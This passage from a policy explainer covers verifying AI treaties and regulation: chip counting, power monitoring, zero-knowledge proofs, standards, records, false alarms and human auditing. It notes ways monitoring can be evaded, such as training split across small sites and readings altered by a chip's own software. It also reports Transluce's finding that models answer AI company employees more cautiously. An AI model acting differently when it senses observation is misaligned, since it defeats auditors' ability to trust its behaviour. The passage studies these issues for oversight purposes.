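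A correct and prompt answer leaves one gigabyte unaccounted for, which is too little to hold a large hidden model. The hash has to be fast enough for the time difference to be measurable. Neighbouring chips also have to answer at the same time, or one could store data for another.

Power measurements are the least intrusive option, since meters can stand outside the building, but they are also the least precise. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is 0.15% of what a 100-megawatt data centre draws, so a run of that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations. Power readings also can't show whether a data centre is training AI or running, say, a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms, and governments in a treaty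 would need to know that rate before basing an accusation on a reading.

More detailed readings help identify training. MIRI describes a 2026 classifier that recognises training from several measurements, including memory use and power. It also describes a way to build classifiers that detect disguised training. Rival states would still need sensors that both trust, because the inspected party could alter readings from the chip's own software.

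All of these methods depend on finding the chips first. In another 2026 paper that MIRI summarises, Robi Rahman simulated training spread across many small sites, each below the size that would trigger monitoring. A developer could pass 10²⁶ operations this way with less than $4 billion of hardware, which a state could afford. Rahman's remedies are mostly conventional, including tracking chips, limiting unregistered hardware and protecting whistleblowers.

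#### How soon this could work

| Method or agreement | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Now, with access to the building | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Rough monitoring of power use | Now | Ansari |
| New devices outside the chip | As little as several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor that saves copies of memory | Under two years to design and test | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
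| Rules for computation in data centres | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Counters built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Limited, even after five years | Harack and colleagues |

Harack and colleagues sound more optimistic than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which says that the vast majority of its approaches need years of research. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the optimism in both papers depends on strong political will. Aaron Scher of MIRI is an author of both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The shortest estimate in the table deserves the most caution, because Harack and colleagues themselves say that many questions remain about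 the cost and difficulty of using network devices at scale.

Work in 2026 has brought governments closer to some of what they need. Cankaya's exact reruns leave much less room for the hidden messages that worried treaty designers, and FlashProve provides evidence about short replies without relying on any country's chips. Neither makes it faster to build a neutral data centre or replace several years' worth of chips. The attacks on enclaves have also weakened the quicker of Harack and colleagues' two designs, which uses the chips' existing security features.

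Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026 and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. They may also arrive too late, because the schemes depend on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips, and this may no longer be true by the time new counters are widespread. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, instead of hardware that can't be tampered with. That seems the right standard, because a broken seal gives the other side grounds to demand an inspection, even though it doesn't prove a violation.

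### Standards, staff and failed checks

A domestic agency that receives its first proof will probably ask whether it may rely on the cryptography. Commitments and attestations raise few problems, because they mostly use hash functions and digital signatures that NIST has already approved. For many federal purposes, however, the software or hardware that implements these algorithms must also be validated under FIPS 140.

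Zero-knowledge proofs are still far from NIST approval. NIST's approved algorithms don't include a general-purpose proof system. NIST has invited cryptographers to submit zero-knowledge proofs for study, and a community group called ZKProof has drafted reference documents, but a study is several steps short of a standard. Many proof systems also use special hash functions that take little computation to prove, and NIST hasn't approved those either. Validation can take more than a year, while proof software improves every few months, so an agency that insisted on validated software would always be using an old version.

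Agencies don't have to wait for a full standard. They could use approved hashes and signatures for the commitments and records, and accept an unapproved proof system in pilot projects where a false proof would do limited harm. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* cites five properties that suit a proof system to this work: it needs no live exchange with the verifier, requires no trusted setup, produces short proofs, accepts programs in a standard form, and resists attacks by quantum computers. Agencies could reasonably start a purchasing specification with these properties.

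Any specification should also allow its cryptographic algorithms to be replaced. In The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House repeats the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment is about the present, but evidence about a model may have to remain convincing for a decade.

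#### Reading the statement

A proof checker outputs "valid" or "invalid", so governments need someone who understands exactly what was proved. For example, a proof might show that the model with a certain commitment, running with 8-bit weights, gave a certain reply to a certain prompt when it always chose the most probable token. A trained reader would notice that this leaves out the safety filter and that the public service picks tokens at random, but someone without training might miss both and tell a minister that the company had proved its chatbot safe.

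The specification should be public and say exactly what each type of evidence has to cover, including the files in the commitment, the permitted settings, the source of the questions and the order of the steps. Outside experts can then find omissions before a company does.

Governments need only a few specialists to assess the evidence, but have found even small teams hard to support. Taylor recalls that the original team at NIST was excellent but lacked both the funding and the access to work alongside the developers. An agency that can't hire its own specialists could share them with other agencies. A proof that anyone can check suits this arrangement because specialists in different countries can examine the same file.

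#### Keeping a record

If a company disputes a finding two years later, the regulator has to show what it checked and when. To do that, its record needs the commitment, the exact version of the checking program and evidence that the questions were random, as well as the proof. For an enclave, the record should also include the manufacturer's certificates and list of known flaws as they stood on the day of the check.

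Courts already accept some of the techniques that verification would use. US federal rules of evidence let a qualified person certify a copied file by comparing hashes, and EU law presumes that a "qualified" electronic timestamp gives the correct date. Neither rule covers what a zero-knowledge proof establishes. An expert would have to explain that to a judge, who may reasonably ask about error rates, published standards and whether other experts accept the method. It would be better for a regulator to settle these questions in its own rules before its first large case.

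#### What follows a failure

A failed check can result from fraud, a software bug, an outdated certificate or bad luck. Bad luck is a serious possibility with statistical tests. Suppose a regulator tests six companies every month with a method that wrongly fails an honest company 1% of the time. It makes 72 checks a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52%

If a government repeats every failed check with an independent method that has the same error rate, and acts only when both checks fail, the chance of acting on a false alarm falls to about 0.7%.

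The rules should set out in advance what happens when a company fails a check. For example, the regulator could first repeat the check, then give the company ten days to explain the result and hand over the relevant logs, and then send an inspector. The regulator would fine the company only if the inspector confirmed that it had served a different model or falsified its records. A company that refused a check or missed the deadline would be treated as having failed, since otherwise a company that had cheated would always choose not to respond.

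A government buying an AI system can act on the evidence sooner than one checking whether a rival state is keeping an agreement, because changing supplier isn't a punishment. A mistaken accusation against the rival could end the agreement.

### Proofs, human auditors and the METR review

Supporters of technical evidence think it can end the conflict between oversight and secrecy. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* compared several proof systems on increasingly complex models and concluded that the approach is practical with the right proof system, especially when the proof can come after the model's answer.

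Security is a further argument for limiting auditors' access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google, describes a market in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, leaving evaluators without the information they need. The seven risks it identifies include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Every auditor with deep access adds to these risks, far more than a zero-knowledge proof or a narrow answer from an enclave would.

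The case for human auditors is that they can find problems nobody thought to specify. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, tells Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's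 methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

No existing proof could have produced METR's review of Anthropic's report, because "the risk is low" isn't the output of a program. Even a proof that every number in the report was genuine would not have answered METR's main objections. METR's most useful finding for a government may be that the report's conclusion was probably right, but for a different reason. The reason matters because a working safeguard can keep working as models improve, while a limit on their capability disappears. METR could reach this finding because its staff read confidential material and judged the argument that connected it to the claim.

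An auditor in METR's position can't easily tell whether the examples a company shows are typical. A complete log with a commitment would help, because the auditor could draw monitoring records at random instead of relying on the company's selection. This would strengthen the human review but not replace it.

Human auditors can lose their independence however much access they have. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find them hard to criticise. Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact sensitive material, but not findings that were merely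 unfavourable. A commitment to the unredacted report would let a regulator check later that the company had respected that limit.

Models also cause problems for human auditors. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported in August that models adapt to whoever seems to be asking, even when the task stays the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Chiodo concludes that auditors have to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, responds that sampling ordinary conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, so a regulator needs random samples as well as staged tests, which people have to devise.

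A third group fears that narrow proofs will crowd out wider scrutiny. Certificates are easy to request and announce, while a review like METR's is slow, expensive and embarrassing for the company. Encryption products partly support this fear, because a product can contain a validated FIPS 140 module and still be easy to break into, and customers don't always realize this. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, gives a similar warning, citing tobacco companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

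But proofs haven't replaced any audits so far. California and New York dropped their audit requirements before zero-knowledge proofs were practical for large models, and California's draft had already postponed audits to 2030 because there were too few auditors. If technical checks handled the repetitive work of confirming which model is running, the few qualified auditors would have more time for questions like METR's.

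Whether they get that time depends on how governments write the rules. A law that accepted a valid proof as "compliance" would give companies a reason to refuse further questions. A safer law would accept the proof only for the claim in its statement, and specify that the proof doesn't limit what an auditor may ask to see.
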